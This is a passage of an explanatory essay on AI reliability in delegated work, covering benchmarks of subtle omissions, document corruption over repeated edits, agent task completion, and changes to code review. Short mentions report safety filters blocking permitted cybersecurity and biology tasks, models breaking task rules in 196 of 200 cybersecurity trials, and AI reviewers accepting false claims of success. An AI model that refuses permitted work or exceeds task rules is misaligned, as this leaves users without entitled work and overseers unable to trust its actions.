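Weak models most often failed to carry out the task. They missed relevant files, submitted something unusable or submitted nothing. A manager would notice most of these failures quickly. Strong models more often left out a requirement, sometimes one hidden in the source files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes this as failing "more quietly". A reviewer would have to know about the requirement already or search the same files to notice the omission.

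The figures show the kinds of failure in each group of models, not the number, and the stronger models failed fewer checks overall. The graders marked against a list of requirements, so the benchmark does not measure how many omissions a manager without the list would miss. Wrong or unfinished analysis and formatting errors remained common in every group, so some failures by strong models are not subtle.

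Better presentation is a real improvement, but it may make the subtle failures even harder to spot, because reviewers can no longer rely on untidy pages as a warning sign. Claude Fable 5 looked at images of its own pages about 21 times per task before submitting them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about once in ten tasks. The models that looked most often produced the best-presented work. In GDPval, a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files as images removed the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

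### Damage over long editing sessions

Some mistakes are hard to spot because they are rare. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested what happens to a document when a model edits it again and again. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation. It measures damage without anyone having to write a correct answer:

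1. The model receives a document and an instruction to change it. For example, it splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives its own result and the reverse instruction, here to merge the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would recover the original.
3. A program written for that field compares the recovered document with the original and gives a score from 0 to 100. It ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter in a recipe instead of 200 g, but marks the model down for 800 g.
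4. The next pair of instructions starts from the recovered document, so the damage accumulates. The main test uses ten pairs, or 20 edits.

The model also receives related files that it does not need, as it might at work. The table shows the average score for some of the 19 models. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one pair of edits lowered the document's score by 10 points or more, which Laban and colleagues call a critical failure.

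| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 66.1 | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average. The scoring gives some parts of a document more weight than others, so this is not the share of words that were wrong. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% and the tips for 20%.

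Average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents deteriorate in sudden drops. Models reproduced a document almost perfectly through several pairs of edits and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single pair. These critical failures caused about 80% of all the damage. Stronger models had fewer of these failures, and had them later.

This pattern makes spot checks unreliable. If one of ten pairs of edits does the damage, a reviewer who examines two pairs at random has only a 20% chance of examining that pair. After a few clean checks, she may also reasonably decide she can stop. The damage stays in the document, so she could find it later by comparing the final version with the original, but that is laborious when the document was supposed to change.

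Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best models mostly kept it but introduced errors. The lawyer can find a missing lease by counting the rows of her table, but she has to read the lease to find a wrong break date.

The four GPT models that Laban and colleagues tested scored 6 points lower on average after 20 edits when they had tools for reading files and running code. GPT-5.4 fell by only 3 points, from 71.5 to 68.3. The researchers had expected that the tools might help, since a model could then change one line without rewriting the whole document. The models usually rewrote the files anyway, although GPT-5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits, compared with 10% for GPT-4.1. The tools were basic, so a well-designed product might do better.

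Models did more damage to longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Its score was 71.5 with unnecessary files included and 77.8 without them. Splitting, merging and categorising material caused more damage than small local changes, so a reviewer with little time should check those edits first.

Nobody checked the work during the experiment's 20 edits. A person would probably have noticed some of the larger losses and restored an earlier version. The models are also improving quickly. Only 16 months separate the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 in the table, and newer models are now in use, although GPT-5 ended no higher than GPT-4.1. Laban and colleagues call a model ready to work on its own in a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Of the 19 models, 17 reached that standard for Python code, but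 even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

### Newer models on longer work

Models still score low on tests that require them to find the context themselves. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects that freelancers completed, in fields such as design, architecture and video, and measures whether a client would accept the model's version. The best agent passed 2.5% of projects at the launch in late 2025 and 4.17% by mid-2026, according to Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026). Brand and Burnham found that agents could not use standard programs such as Photoshop, which explains some of the difficulty.

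Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 300 experts from 55 fields to build *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of long tasks with results that a grader can verify. Leading agents completed about one task in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. Snorkel AI, one of the companies behind the benchmark, reports in its article *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) that these agents completed fewer than 1% of the hardest group of tasks on average.

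OpenAI's later results on the same benchmark look much better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 and GPT-6 Astra 59.3, according to the software company Vellum, and IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored another 5.2 points higher. But OpenAI's latest comparison gives credit for partly finished tasks, and the earlier scores probably do too. A model that met 60% of the requirements on every task would score 60 without completing any of them. The scores have improved steadily, but they don't measure how often a user can accept the work without finishing it herself.

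GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, covers eleven fields and allows models eight hours per task. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 12%. In the finance tasks, a model has to search about 2,000 files on an invented takeover, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Only Gemini 4 Carbon completed any of the finance tasks, and no model completed any of the legal ones, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish report on the test.

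Safety filters lowered some of these scores by blocking work on cybersecurity and biology. The 14 companies that wrote the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, so they benefit from tests that expose weaknesses. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, the models broke at least one of the task's rules. A reviewer might not see these violations from the finished work.

A model that usually succeeds can still be hard to rely on. In a test about spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK. It got the other 37.5% wrong at least once, so at least 7.5% of all its answers were wrong. Comparing repeated answers would expose some of these mistakes, but not those the model makes every time.

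By December 2026, newer models had also overtaken the summer's leaders on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase*. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the v1.1 leaderboard with a rating of 1,811, compared with 1,653 for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The ratings only compare models with one another, so they do not show how many tasks any model fully completed.

### What software firms do about review

Programmers have had the most practice at reviewing work by models. They usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues read before the changes are added to the shared code. Developers interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI had made pull requests larger, more numerous and sometimes worse, and that some submitters took too little responsibility for them. They described tired reviewers who skimmed changes or skipped them. AI also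 helped by clearing up minor problems before a person looked at the code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports on a company that required its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. By April 2026, each developer was producing about 1.8 times as many pull requests. If these figures apply to the same months, people reviewed roughly 38% more pull requests per developer than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about fivefold.

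Human reviewers remained careful with the work they still reviewed. After the mandate, and adjusting for size, pull requests written with AI received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to be accepted once human review began. The company kept up by letting some work skip human review, not by making reviewers faster.

The code did not obviously get worse either. Reverts, in which developers undo a change they have already accepted, rose 1.4 times per developer, but pull requests rose more, so there were about 22% fewer reverts per pull request. This is the best evidence here that a firm can reduce human checking without much visible harm, but it comes from one company. Developers also revert only the mistakes they notice, and some faults in code take months to appear. Like the judges in Advani's tests, the AI reviewers may often accept false claims of success.

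StrongDM, a software company, goes further and tells its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", according to *Level Up!* This removes *R* from the formula, which makes sense if automatic tests catch most failures and the firm can easily undo the rest. Programmers often have both advantages, but the lawyer has no automatic test for whether a break date is right, and her client can't easily undo the purchase of the shops.
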